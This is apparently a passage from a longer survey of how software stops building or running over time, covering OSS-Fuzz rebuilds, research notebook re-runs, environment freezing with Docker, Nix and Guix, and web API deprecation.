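The OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. When it confirms a crash, it files a report with the input that caused it. Each report is evidence that the program built and ran at the time. Researchers want to rebuild these old versions to test tools that find or repair security flaws. A system called ARVO rebuilds both the flawed version and the fixed one.

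In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) ran 14,159 such cases through ARVO, and 9,868 (69.7%) failed. ARVO tries to restore old dependencies and replace missing downloads, so rerunning the original recipes without these repairs might have produced even more failures.

Other features of the study raise the failure rate. To succeed, a case had to complete both the rebuild and the checks that follow it, which is harder than producing an image. Failures of the researchers' own infrastructure also counted as failed cases. The sample has a larger share of projects outside C and C++ than OSS-Fuzz as a whole, and the researchers had to extend ARVO to handle them. C and C++ account for 83.5% of the reports in the tracker data, but only about 52% of the failures with detailed logs.

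When Nourry and Higo later tried to repair 2,451 of the failed cases, 286 (11.7%) built successfully without any repair. They could not determine why. If the same share of all 9,868 failures was temporary, the lasting failure rate would be about 62%. This correction is rough because they chose the 2,451 cases partly for how promising they looked.

A further check suggests that temporary failures are easy to mistake for decay. Nourry and Higo retried cases that had built with a repair, once with the repair and once without it. In 25 of the 49 usable pairs, the build succeeded both times. An outside server may have recovered in the meantime, or the first failure may have been a passing fault.

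The failures were often related. The researchers grouped the 4,513 cases with detailed logs by type of failure, build stage and error message. The ten largest of the 1,106 groups contained 31% of the cases, while 727 groups contained only one case each. In one recurring problem, a source code archive for netCDF, a library for scientific data, was no longer available at its old address. Redirecting the download helped restore 67 builds. Cases in the same group can still have different causes, and fixing the first error often exposes another.

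Nourry and Higo also took 884 cases that had failed at first, from 23 projects, and compared the older half of each project's cases with the newer half. The older half was harder to restore in five projects, easier in ten, and no different in the other eight. These results are not evidence that older cases are harder to restore once they have failed.

This does not contradict the Java results, in which older commits compiled less often. An old build may be more likely to fail than a new one and yet be just as easy to fix, for instance if both need a new download address. Testing whether age makes failure more likely would also require the ages of the cases that succeeded.

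### Causes and rates compared

In all three groups, programs failed because their builds relied on outside files that other people controlled, though the evidence on causes is clearest for the Java projects. Of the commits that stopped compiling between 2014 and 2020, 59% failed while Maven was finding or downloading files. The true share may be higher, because the "other" category in the second Java experiment includes failed network connections.

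Base images caused few of the Docker failures, but retired base images for Go and Rust were a recurring problem in OSS-Fuzz. The Docker builds were all less than two years old, while the OSS-Fuzz cases come from a range of years, so more of their base images may have had time to disappear. The contrast could also arise because the two collections use different images.

The table shows which results compare builds with a known earlier success.

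| Study | Builds tested | Known to have worked before? | Time since then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes-Bermejo and colleagues | 22,737 Java commits | Yes, in 2014 | About 5.5 years | 63.7% still built |
| Malka and colleagues | 5,298 Docker builds | Yes, in 2023 | Less than 2 years | 72.4% still built |
| *Dockerfile Flakiness* | 8,132 projects with Dockerfiles | Yes, at the start | 9 months | 90.2% never failed |
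| Tufano and colleagues | Histories of 100 Java projects | No | Unknown | 38% built on average |
| Solarin | 2,000 repositories | No | Unknown | 56.2% built |
| Nourry and Higo | 14,159 OSS-Fuzz cases | Yes, at the time of the report | Varies | 30.3% completed |

The first two rows give decay rates. The third gives an upper limit on lasting decay, because some of the failed builds later recovered. The OSS-Fuzz cases have a baseline, but the overall rate can't be converted into a yearly rate because it combines cases of different ages and counts faults in the testing system as failures.

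The Docker builds seem to have decayed much faster than the Java commits, losing 28% in less than two years, while the Java commits lost 36% in about five and a half. One possible reason is that Dockerfiles install operating-system packages as well as the program's own libraries, and package repositories sometimes remove old versions, whereas Maven Central usually keeps its releases.

Some of the difference between Java and Docker may also come from when each count started. Many of the Java commits were already years old when they compiled in 2014, so the most fragile versions had probably failed before the count began. The Docker count began with builds that had just succeeded, and it included fragile recipes that would break within months.

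## What happens when old research code is run again

Researchers often publish the code behind a paper and then move on to another project, so re-running that code years later seems like a natural test of how neglect affects software. This test is more demanding than a rebuild because the program has to run to the end and its output can be compared with the results in the paper.

Studies that re-run old research code often report low success rates. These usually reflect both decay and faults that were there from the start, since the re-run is often the first time anyone but the author has tried the code.

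### Notebooks from biomedical papers

A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines text, blocks of code called cells, and usually the output from the author's last run. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) searched an archive of biomedical articles for papers that mentioned Jupyter notebooks and the code-hosting site GitHub. They downloaded the notebooks from the linked repositories and used a script to try to run those written in Python.

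| Stage | Notebooks | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the linked repositories | 27,271 | |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 4,693 |
| Selected for a re-run | 15,817 | 6,761 |
| Dependencies installed | 10,388 | 5,429 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 9,185 |
| Gave the same results as before | 879 | 324 |

Of the notebooks found, 4.4% ran without an error. The share was 7.6% among those selected and 11.6% among those whose dependencies installed. The 4.4% figure is of little use here because it is based on a total that includes notebooks in other languages, which nobody tried to run.

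According to the paper's abstract, the 15,817 selected notebooks had declared their dependencies in standard files, but according to its main text, only 11,818 notebooks were in repositories with such files. Where a repository had none, the script installed Anaconda, a bundle of common scientific packages. Some of the 15,817 therefore probably had no list of dependencies, and if one of those needed a package outside the bundle, it failed because its author hadn't listed that package.

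Samuel and Mietchen could not determine why the 5,429 failed installations failed. They found no badly written or contradictory dependency files in these cases, and suspect problems with transitive dependencies. Decay could well be responsible, for instance if an old release no longer installs.

Another 9,100 notebooks installed and then stopped with an error. In 6,588 of them (72%), Python could not find or import a module (a unit of code, often from a package). Usually the author had never listed the package. But the same error appears when a later release removes or renames a module, and the script installed the newest release whenever the author had given no version number, so these errors include both original faults and decay.

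Most of the 1,249 errors about missing files were probably there when the code was published. They occur when the code points to a folder on the author's computer, or when the author leaves the data out of the repository. Another 390 notebooks failed because they used an undefined name. This can happen if the author ran the cells in a different order from the script, which ran each cell once from top to bottom. The remaining 873 errors were of other kinds, and the bookkeeper's missing `append` would belong in this group.

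Decay could account for as many as 12,890 of the 15,817 notebooks (81%) if it caused every failed installation, every module error and all 873 of the remaining errors, or for almost none if authors' omissions caused nearly all of them. The script also recorded only the first error in each notebook, so a missing data file may hide a broken package further down.

The notebooks are also not independent of one another. About three-quarters of those downloaded came from repositories with at least ten notebooks, where one faulty dependency list can prevent every notebook in the repository from running.

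Pimentel and colleagues had earlier re-run notebooks from GitHub in general. According to *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, 24.11% ran and 4.03% gave the same results. The team ran the cells in the order the notebooks' authors had last run them, which may partly explain why a higher share ran. Researchers' choices can change these rates a lot even when the code stays the same.

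### Kaggle notebooks that had already been scored

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs each entrant's notebook in a container and scores its predictions, so it has a record that the code once worked on a machine other than the author's. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) used that record as a baseline in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*. From 51,743 notebooks, they kept 12,106 that were written in Python, had run successfully within ten minutes, earned a non-zero score and used only the competition's data. The oldest notebook dates from September 2016, and the collection ends in May 2025.

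This design is much stronger than the biomedical study's. A notebook that was missing a package or needed a file stored only on the author's laptop would have failed the first time it ran on Kaggle, and the study would have excluded it.

Jin and colleagues ran each notebook up to ten times in a recent version of Kaggle's container, and 3,171 (26%) reproduced their original score. If a notebook's score varied between runs, they counted it as reproduced if a t-test, which accounts for that variation, found no statistically significant difference between the average new score and the original. If the score was the same every time, they counted it as reproduced if it was within 10% of the original.

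One of the failures involved XGBoost, a library that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. The notebook was an entry in a December 2021 Kaggle competition, where it scored 0.875, and its data had classes numbered from 1 to 7. Newer versions of XGBoost require class numbers to start at 0, so the training step now stops with an error. Comparing public interfaces across versions can miss a change in behaviour like this one.

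Altogether, 5,217 notebooks (43%) still produced a file of predictions, but 2,046 of these did not reproduce their original score. Some of those 2,046 may still work exactly as before. Kaggle keeps most of its test data private, so Jin and colleagues graded the notebooks with a benchmark that splits the public training data into new training and test sets. Training and testing a notebook on different data can change its score even if no software has changed.

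The t-test can fail a notebook whose scores have barely changed. If a notebook originally scored 0.880 and now scores 0.8750, 0.8751 and 0.8752, it fails because the gap is large compared with the variation between runs, even though the new scores are within 1% of the original. A notebook that now scores 0.81 every time passes under the 10% rule, although its score is further from the original. A notebook with erratic scores passes easily because the test can hardly detect a difference.

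Probably between 26% and 43% of the notebooks still worked, though neither figure is a strict limit. Erratic notebooks may have inflated the 26%, and a few notebooks without a usable file may have written a file in a format the grader didn't expect. Even so, more than half of the notebooks had once produced predictions and no longer did. Jin and colleagues also inspected a sample of notebooks that had gone through their automated repair system. Before repair, libraries had caused 55% of the crashes and the environment another 39%, which is what one would expect from decay.

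### Installing the versions of the time

Jin and colleagues also tried running the notebooks with older software, in case newer software had broken them. Kaggle no longer offers its containers from more than two years ago, so they had to reconstruct the old environments. They used a tool to list the packages that each notebook imports. A script then chose the newest release of each package from before the submission date and a version of Python from that time, and installed them inside the same modern container. The share of notebooks that reproduced their score fell to 12%.

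| Outcome | Current versions | Versions from the submission date |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, no errors | 1,271 | 972 |
| Same score despite errors | 1,900 | 515 |
| Predictions, but a different score | 2,046 | 2,717 |
| No usable predictions | 6,592 | 7,313 |
| Timed out, would not install or saved no output | 297 | 589 |

Most of the drop comes from notebooks that reproduce their score despite an error in something inessential, such as a chart. The number of notebooks that ran without any error hardly changed, falling from 1,907 to 1,851, including those with the wrong score. Failed installations explain little of the drop, since only 365 notebooks had an old environment that could not be set up.

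More likely, the reconstructed environments often differed from those the notebooks had run in. The script chose the newest release on the day of submission, which was not necessarily the one in Kaggle's container. For a notebook from 1 October 2021, for example, it would choose Python 3.9, because version 3.10 came out three days later, but Kaggle may still have been using an older version.

The script also seems to have chosen versions by date only for the packages that a notebook imports directly, so the installer could combine a 2019 package with much newer transitive dependencies. The rest of the container and the graphics hardware were still modern, so an old machine-learning library could run into the kind of driver problem that the PyTorch user had. Jin and colleagues do not measure how many notebooks each of these problems affected.

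They conclude that installing old package versions is not a reliable general remedy. That is fair when a script chooses the versions by date, but it doesn't show that the notebooks would fail in their original containers, which would already have the right combination of packages.

People who choose old versions by hand may do better. In *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the results of eight published models of health services. They planned to install the software versions that the original authors had specified or that were available at publication. This worked for the models in Python. In R, a language for statistics, it was so difficult that they installed the latest versions and changed the code where necessary. Eight models are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study shows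 that returning to old Python packages can work when somebody deals with the conflicts.

### Faults that date from publication

Heather and colleagues spent up to 28 hours on a single model. They fully reproduced four of the eight models and partly reproduced the others, matching between 12.5% and 94.1% of the published results for each. The main technical obstacles were missing code, such as the code that ran a scenario or drew a figure, and parameters that differed between the article and the program, neither of which develops with age. A script that only ran each model and recorded whether the results matched would have counted such cases as failures, and a reader might then have attributed them to decay.

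These faults can also be seen in very recent code, which has had little time to decay. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) manually tried to run 19 notebooks from papers that *Nature* published in 2024. They installed missing packages and spent up to an hour on other errors. Only two notebooks were fully reproducible. Two more remained undecided, one because its script didn't finish in time and the other because they couldn't find a file in a very large dataset.

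Of the 15 notebooks that definitely failed, 11 did so because they lacked data files that were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper's data statement. The other four had problems with modules or dependencies. Only these four failures look like decay, and some of them are doubtful. Two notebooks called functions that weren't in the modules they named, possibly because the authors had written the wrong name. One had conflicting library versions, and one needed a specific version of a module that the researchers couldn't download.

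The same kind of fault appears in R code. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 R files from Harvard Dataverse, where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. The files dated from 2010 to 2020, and 74% failed in a clean environment. After automatic corrections, the failure rate fell to 56%. The corrections removed file paths specific to one computer, standardised the text encoding and loaded the libraries that the code used, according to *OpenSAFELY*, an article about a platform for analysing health records.

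Simple corrections fixed about a quarter of the failures, and most of the faults they corrected were already there when the authors deposited the files. The remaining 56% failure rate is still not a measure of decay, because it would include, for example, files that need data nobody deposited as well as files that a newer version of R had broken.

Some tests, by design, count code that stopped working together with code that never worked. In *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, the researchers installed the newest versions of R and its packages unless the code's authors had asked for particular versions, and they generally didn't fix even minor faults in the code. Code also failed if it needed a package that had since disappeared from CRAN, the main R registry. These rules help show whether published code is usable today, but not whether it failed because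 a package disappeared later or because of a typing error that was there from the start.

Reproduction succeeds most often when authors supply everything that others need. Heather and colleagues cite work on management-science papers in which 95% of studies were fully or largely reproducible, excluding those with inaccessible data. Including those studies lowers the figure to 68%. *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, requires authors to share their code and gives them a checklist to follow.

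Computer scientists seem to have these problems too. Shulepov (2026) reports in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* that Collberg and Proebsting had substantial difficulty both obtaining and rebuilding the software behind computer-systems papers. Difficulty obtaining code is separate from decay, since code that an author never released may still run well on the author's own computer.

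Shulepov's experiment gives some idea of how many failures are due to the environment. He selected 39 cases from machine-learning research repositories and chose the code version and command for each before running any of them. Only 13 worked at first. He then tried to restore some of the others by changing packages and other parts of the environment, but his rules didn't allow him to edit the source code. Eleven more worked, for a total of 24.

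In those 11 cases, the source code was still sound and the problem lay outside it. They make up 42% of the 26 initial failures, and the share might have been higher if Shulepov had seriously attempted all 26 instead of 18. But an environment can also be wrong from the start. The obstacles included signs of decay, such as removed functions and obsolete packages, as well as requirements that the authors had never declared. Shulepov warns that failure today is not direct evidence that the work was irreproducible when published.

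He mainly wanted to see whether a repository's own checks would notice deliberate changes. One of these changes loosened a pinned dependency so that newer versions could be installed. In four cases a different version was installed as a result, and two of those four programs then stopped working. The sample is tiny, but each program had worked immediately before the change, so none was broken from the start.

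### Whether older code fails more often

Samuel and Mietchen had no baseline, but they found that notebooks from newer repositories did not generally have higher success rates than those from older ones. Errors per notebook were highest for papers from 2021 and did not rise steadily with the age of the paper.

This suggests that faults present from the start account for most of the failures, but it is weak evidence against decay. A repository can be older than the notebooks in it, and its owners may have updated it since creating it. The script also installed the Python version named in each notebook, which would have protected old notebooks from some changes in the language. So few notebooks succeeded at any age that moderate decay would be hard to detect.

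Among the 1,203 notebooks that ran, older ones seem more likely to give different results from the original. Of those that named Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, 815 gave the original results and at most one gave different results. For Python 3.6, 50 gave the same results and 184 gave different ones, and for Python 2.7 the counts were 10 and 90. Old notebooks that run without an error may therefore still give wrong answers.

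The older notebooks may have given different results because of their age, their missing version numbers or both. Only one of the 324 notebooks with different results came with a standard dependency file, so nearly all ran with whatever versions the Anaconda bundle supplied. Samuel and Mietchen think this difference in documentation is important, because random numbers or changing data would not be expected to affect mainly the notebooks without dependency lists.

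The biomedical study also could have measured decay directly but did not. Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title, had reported a first run from February 2021, in which 396 of 4,169 notebooks (9.5%) ran without an error. The share in 2023 was 7.6%. This fall may not reflect decay, because the number of notebooks selected had almost quadrupled and the added notebooks may have been worse to begin with. The later search covered the same archive, so it presumably found many of the original 396 again. The share of those that still ran would have been a true survival rate, but the study compares the two totals instead.

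### How far low success rates overstate decay

The *Nature* notebooks show how large the error can be. Suppose they were all two years old, about the oldest they could have been, when Kashiwa and colleagues tried them. If every notebook had worked at publication and the 17 without a confirmed success had all decayed, the half-life would be about seven months. If only the four with module or dependency problems had decayed, it would be nearly six years.

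The true figure for those notebooks could lie between the two, because a missing data file can hide later errors. Authors usually import their packages at the top of a notebook, so most of the 11 that lacked data had probably got past that step. But they would have stopped before any later call to a function that had changed, as `append` did.

The Kaggle results leave much less room for this kind of error, and they still show heavy losses. Jin and colleagues don't report results by age, so their 26% cannot be converted into a proper half-life. If all the notebooks had been four years old, the half-life would be about two years, or a little over three if every notebook that still produced predictions counts as working. Both figures are much shorter than the eight and a half years for the Java commits. Machine-learning libraries may change faster than Java ones, and the Kaggle notebooks had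 to run and score well, whereas the Java code only had to compile.

Those losses apply to code that somebody takes out of its original environment and runs in a current one.

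## How much freezing the environment helps

The Kaggle notebooks might have kept working if someone had preserved the software they ran on. Several methods can freeze an environment, but each leaves something for the user to fetch or supply later.

| Method | What it fixes | What the user still has to fetch or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Version numbers of packages, usually from one registry | The packages, the language runtime and the operating system |
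| Dockerfile | The build steps and their order | The base image and every package the steps install |
| Stored container image | All the program's files, including its packages | The image itself, a kernel, and suitable hardware and drivers |
| Nix or Guix | Every declared input to the build, including the compiler | Source code or ready-built packages, a kernel and hardware |
| Dated package archive | The packages on offer on a given day | The packages, from the archive, and a recipe that asks for that day |

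None of these methods fixes a remote service.

### Pinned versions and Dockerfiles

Pinning pandas would have kept `append` for the bookkeeper, but the new computer might have come with a newer Python that the old pandas didn't support. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) point out in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* that lock files aren't enough for programs that depend on software from more than one ecosystem. Someone also has to record the versions while the program still works. In the Kaggle trial, old versions that a script chose by date did worse than current ones.

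Pinning is the most common advice for making Dockerfiles reproducible, but in the 2026 Docker study, following such advice barely predicted which builds still worked. Malka and colleagues drew 22 rules from the literature, half of them about pinning. They checked which Dockerfiles broke each rule, mostly with the tool hadolint, and ran a regression to see which violations were associated with failed builds. The rules were only slightly better at predicting how many packages changed version, explaining 12% of the variation. Following a few of the pinning rules even seemed to make the rebuilt images slightly less faithful to the originals.

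Malka's team suspects that other factors interfered, such as changes in the base image or the system's package manager. The rules are also a crude measure of pinning. A Dockerfile that starts from `python:3.13-slim` satisfies the rule to name a version, even though the image behind that name changes. Eight of the rules concern temporary files, which have little obvious effect on whether a build will work two years later.

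Pinning can also cause builds to fail. If a Linux distribution removes an old package version from its servers, a Dockerfile that requires that version stops building, while an unpinned one installs the replacement and continues. In a regression, these failures partly offset the ones that pinning prevents, so the weak result doesn't show that thorough pinning is useless, especially if few Dockerfiles in the sample pinned everything.

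A dated archive removes the risk that a package version will disappear, for as long as the archive lasts. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (Courtès, Sample and colleagues, 2024) explains that Debian's snapshot service holds every version of every Debian package since 2005. A Dockerfile can install packages from it as they stood on a particular day. Other ecosystems offer weaker protection. PyPI keeps releases indefinitely but doesn't commit to doing so, and the package managers Brew and Spack download source code from wherever its developers put it.

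### Stored images

A stored image avoids most of these problems because it already contains the packages, but someone has to keep it. For 3,620 of the builds in the Docker study, the logs recorded where the developers had stored the image. Less than two years later, Malka and colleagues could retrieve only 1,541 of those images (43%).

At a constant rate, that would be a half-life of about a year and a half. The half-life is probably longer for images that someone means to keep, because the images in this sample came from automated build jobs, and developers routinely delete such images. Some of the missing images may also still exist in private storage.

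The recipes outlasted the images, since 72% of the Dockerfiles still built. The rate was also 72% among builds with a surviving image (1,116 of 1,541), so an image's survival seems unrelated to whether its recipe still worked. If the recipes for the missing images worked at the same rate, about 16% of the 3,620 builds had lost both and 84% still had at least one. However, a rebuilt image usually contains different package versions from the original.

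### How Nix describes a build

Nix and Guix are called functional package managers because they treat a package as a mathematical function of its inputs, so the same inputs should produce the same package. Malka and colleagues illustrate this with Nix's recipe for nano, a small text editor.

The recipe gives nano's version number, a build option, the address of its source code and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the source code that changes if the source code does. The recipe also names ncurses, a library that nano needs, but doesn't give its version. That version comes from Nixpkgs, the collection that includes this recipe. Anyone who wants to build the same nano years later must therefore record which revision of Nixpkgs they used.

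Nix then evaluates the recipe, turning it into a complete, machine-readable description called a derivation. The derivation for nano specifies ncurses 6.4, version 5.2 of the shell that runs the build, the build script and the settings to use. It refers to ncurses by ncurses's own derivation, which lists its inputs in turn, so the description covers indirect dependencies as well as direct ones.

Nix computes another hash from all these inputs and puts it in the name of the folder where the finished program will go. A nano built with a different ncurses gets a different folder, so both versions can sit on the same machine. Nix first checks whether a cache (a server with ready-built packages) has a package under that name. If so, Nix downloads it. Otherwise, Nix builds the program in a sandbox, which is meant to hide everything on the machine that the derivation doesn't list. If the downloaded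 source code doesn't match its hash, the build stops.

A recipe tied to a 2022 revision of Nixpkgs would have given the bookkeeper's new computer the 2022 versions of pandas, Python and the libraries they depend on. The computer would still have run the 2023 kernel and used the exchange-rate service as it was in 2023.

### Rebuilding Nix packages after six years

In the 2024 study, Malka and colleagues tested Nix in two stages. They first took 200 revisions of Nixpkgs from 2017 to 2023, about eleven days apart, and evaluated them with a recent version of Nix. They compared the resulting folder names with those the project's build service had recorded at the time. Matching names mean matching build environments, because each name contains a hash of the build's inputs.

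Of 7,010,516 packages, 99.99% matched. That total counts a package again in every revision that includes it, so there were far fewer distinct programs. The exceptions used features that let a recipe use information outside its declared inputs, such as the running version of Nix. This stage showed, without building anything, that old recipes still describe the same environments, which is necessary for a rebuild but doesn't guarantee one.

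For the second stage, the researchers took the oldest revision, from 2017, and tried six years later to rebuild the 14,461 packages that had originally built successfully. Of these, 14,452 (99.94%) built again. Three of the nine failures occurred because a build script rejected the newer kernel or operating system. Another package failed a single test, perhaps by chance, and one failed because its tests used a certificate that had since expired.

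This result has a clear baseline and is far better than the 72% for Dockerfiles after less than two years. At a constant rate, it would imply a half-life of more than 6,000 years, which is absurd. The experiment relied on the Nix cache throughout. Nix downloaded each package's dependencies ready-built and compiled only the package itself, whose source code was also still available from the cache.

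The researchers did not test whether anyone could rebuild the whole collection without the cache. They expect this to be much harder, because one failed package would prevent everything that depends on it from being built. If a program needed 500 packages and each had the observed 0.06% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 27%. This estimate assumes that every package's source code is available.

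A larger follow-up also depended on the cache. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 revisions. Between 99.68% and 99.95% of each revision's packages built, but the sample left out packages whose original output was missing from the cache. Apart from a dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% of packages were bit-for-bit identical to the originals. The rest are not necessarily faulty, since about 15% of the differing packages that the team could analyse contained the build date, which changes every time.

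### Who keeps the caches and sources

The cache that made these results possible costs money. In January 2026 it held about 720 tebibytes, according to *Garbage collecting cache.nixos.org*, a post on the project's forum. Amazon's free credits used to roughly cover the storage, but the foundation behind the project now also pays a growing sum each month. The post proposes to start by deleting nearly 100 terabytes of system images, which users can rebuild from other packages in the cache. An earlier notice, *Upcoming Garbage Collection for cache.nixos.org*, says the project had previously tried to keep everything it built.

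In a forum discussion of a funding appeal by the NixOS Foundation, one participant put its savings at about €230,000 and said that preparing for the end of sponsorship was one of the main reasons for creating it. Still, many programs depend on the same cache. If it lost many packages at once, a large number of otherwise well-preserved programs would become hard to rebuild at the same time.

Results from Guix suggest that if users had to go back to the original sources, they would find most of the code unchanged, but not all of it. In January 2024, Courtès and colleagues tried to download the source code for every package in several past releases of Guix from its original address, with all backups switched off. They found that 96.4% was still available unchanged for the December 2022 release, and 91.5% for the May 2019 release.

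At the five-year loss rate, a single source would have a half-life of well over 30 years. But a program that needs 20 sources would have only a 17% chance of finding all of them after five years, assuming losses are independent. Widely used sources may last longer than average, but losing one does more damage. The source code for one version of OpenJDK, a free implementation of Java, was no longer at its address, and 184 other packages depended on it.

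Guix can look for lost sources in the Software Heritage archive. Courtès and colleagues confirmed that the archive held 85.5% of the 68,473 sources that Guix had used since 2019. The archive was missing 21.3% of the sources in the 2019 collection but 1.3% of those in the January 2024 collection, mainly because Software Heritage only began collecting from Guix's lists in September 2020. An archive can't save a source that disappears before it is copied, so starting early matters more than the choice of tool. Nix also sends its source lists to Software Heritage, but as of 2024 it could not automatically fetch lost sources from there.

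### Containers built years later

Building a container for an old program is much less useful if nobody kept its original environment. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues took 443 notebooks from 116 of the repositories in the earlier biomedical study. For each repository, a script collected the declared dependencies, added any other packages the notebooks imported and wrote a Dockerfile based on Python 3.10. It then ran the notebooks in the new container.

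This resolved the installation errors in 64 of the 96 repositories that had them. Yet only 59 notebooks (13%) ran without an error, and only 15 reproduced all their original output. Errors about missing files rose from 26 to 93, and errors about missing modules from 80 to 172, because more notebooks got far enough to hit them. The number of failing notebooks fell only from about 407 to 384. The paper also gives a success rate of 71.5% for repositories without a dependency list, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

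The trial is therefore weak evidence about freezing itself. If no version number was recorded for a package, the script installed a current version, so many containers preserved the environment of the trial instead of the original one. Some differences in output also weren't caused by decay, since 114 notebooks used random numbers, the current time or something else that varies between runs.

In 2020 the journal *ReScience C* ran the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, in which scientists tried to re-run the code behind their own papers from at least ten years earlier. Malka and colleagues report that participants generally succeeded, but with significant difficulty. They give no counts, and scientists whose code could not be repaired may not have taken part. The original authors are also more likely than other people to have any missing files and to know which packages they used, so the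 challenge is better evidence that authors can revive their old code than that the code would still work without them.

### The costs of freezing

A frozen program also keeps its security faults, including any discovered after the freeze. Advice on freezing therefore conflicts. In their literature review, Malka and colleagues found that some authors recommend pinning a base image to its exact contents, while others prefer a name that still receives updates. One source warned that pinned packages need "continuous maintenance", which an abandoned program doesn't get. The review doesn't measure how quickly known faults accumulate. The danger also depends on the program. The bookkeeper's script contacts one service and reads the shop's own files, so an attacker has few ways in. A public web server with equally old packages would be far more exposed.

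The machine that runs a frozen program keeps changing too. A container image is usually built for one type of processor, and the PyTorch user's driver problem can return. The three Nix packages that rejected a newer kernel or operating system had a similar problem, even though a sandbox was supposed to hide those details. The expired certificate shows that the date alone can break a build. Courtès and colleagues say that ten years of work on Guix have revealed clock and hardware problems that don't appear within a single year.

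Old software can also fail when a remote service changes. Guix has a command that restores an earlier version of its package collection, including the code that fetches lost sources from Software Heritage. When Software Heritage began redirecting some requests to another address, Guix's code didn't follow the redirect and could no longer recover those sources automatically, although they were still in the archive. Guix's developers can fix such a bug in new versions, but the restored old code still contains it. They have since moved some downloading into a separate background program that can stay current while the rest remains frozen, but somebody still has to update it.

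## How long web APIs stay compatible and available

An unchanged copy of the bookkeeper's program would still fetch exchange rates from somebody else's computer every night. It does so through a web API, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs over the internet. Users of pandas can keep an old release, but clients of a web API often can't decline an upgrade, because the service runs only on the provider's machines, as *How Does Web Service API Evolution Affect Clients?* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2013) points out.

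A web API is a set of operations, each a kind of request, such as asking GitHub for a list of a user's projects. The address that receives the request is called the endpoint. A versioned API has a version number, often in the address, so the provider can run old and new versions side by side. Clients of a deprecated version keep working until the provider retires it.

### Twitter replaces its first version

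In September 2012, Twitter announced version 1.1 of its API and gave developers six months to stop using version 1. Espinha, Zaidman and Gross (2014) report in *Web API Growing Pains* that the new version required every client to identify itself, stopped offering XML alongside JSON, and changed the limits on how often a client could make requests. A program written for version 1 therefore needed a new address, and possibly a login and new code to read the responses.

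Twitter had planned to switch off version 1 of its API in March 2013, but on the day it ran a "blackout test" instead, making the old version fail for an hour and then restoring it. It scheduled two more tests, two weeks apart, to alert people who had missed the announcement. Developers welcomed the tests, but a blackout only helps if someone notices it. A program that calls the service once a night would have had about a 12% chance of running during at least one of three randomly timed one-hour blackouts. It would probably have run normally until Twitter shut the old version down permanently.

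The amount of repair work depended on how the client's developers had organised their code. TwiProwl was a one-file script, so only that file needed changes. In netputweets, a Twitter interface for mobile phones, developers had to edit 15 files, many of which contained their own copy of Twitter's address.

### How much notice providers give

Espinha and colleagues also compared the policies of four large providers and interviewed six client developers, two of whom worked with the web APIs of financial institutions.

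| Provider | Stated notice | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | One year | Gave clients of version 2 three years, then six more months |
| Twitter | None | Gave six months for version 1, then ran blackout tests |
| Facebook | 90 days | Kept to the 90 days |
| Netflix | None | Kept both versions, but gave clients three months to move to a new address |
| Financial institutions | Not given | Kept all old versions indefinitely |

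An unmaintained client could have kept working for years with the Google Maps API, or for a few months with Facebook's. Facebook's API had no version numbers, so clients could not stay on an old version. Facebook introduced breaking changes in 16 of the 17 months from January 2012 to May 2013, though a given client would have used only some of the affected features.

The stated periods aren't guarantees. Google exempted changes required by law or by a security risk, and changes that would avoid a "substantial economic or material technical burden". Facebook could make security and privacy changes without notice. Keeping old versions isn't enough either, because a Netflix client that used a supported version would still have failed if it kept calling the old address.

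The two developers who worked with financial institutions thought the providers kept old versions because too much was at stake. Unlike the others, these services were also paid. For a program that has to last, the provider's policy may matter more than any average for web APIs. However, four companies and a few interviews are too few to show how common each policy is.

### Any change, a breaking change and disappearance

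Larger studies compare successive descriptions of an API written in OpenAPI. This standard format lists an API's operations, inputs and responses. A tool can compare two descriptions much as Clirr compares two releases of a Java library.

*To deprecate or to simply drop operations?* (Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso, 2022) examines 41,627 APIs whose descriptions, collected from GitHub between December 2020 and December 2021, had at least two recorded versions. About half of these APIs had gained or lost at least one operation, judging by the study's counts. In 9,779 of them, developers had only added operations, which rarely harms existing clients.

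Removing an operation breaks any client that uses it, and about 25% of the APIs had removed at least one. In only 263 APIs (0.6%) did developers mark an operation as deprecated in the API's description before removing it. In 10,242 (24.6%), they removed operations without that warning.

About 14.7% of the roughly 460,000 operations that weren't deprecated when first recorded were later removed without a deprecation and were still missing at the end. We can't convert this figure to a yearly rate because the APIs' histories differ in length. The figure probably also overstates the danger to real clients. Half of the removals came within ten days of the operation's appearance, which looks more like developers revising a draft than a provider retiring a service, and the researchers couldn't tell which APIs were already in use. Developers later restored about 11% of what they removed.

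Many operations were short-lived, which fits the interviews in Espinha's study, where every interviewee found new APIs unstable. The risk to a client may therefore fall as an API gets older. If so, a rate measured on young APIs would be too high for established ones.

*A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) studied 1,368 RESTful APIs, the most common style of web API, using descriptions from APIs.guru, a public directory that includes services such as Gmail and Slack. The study excluded trial versions, which makes its sample closer to what clients use. Of the 1,368 APIs, 212 had more than one version on record. Of the roughly 850 steps from one version to the next, 251 (about 29%) introduced a breaking change. Raemaekers and colleagues found a similar share, 30% of updates, on Maven Central.

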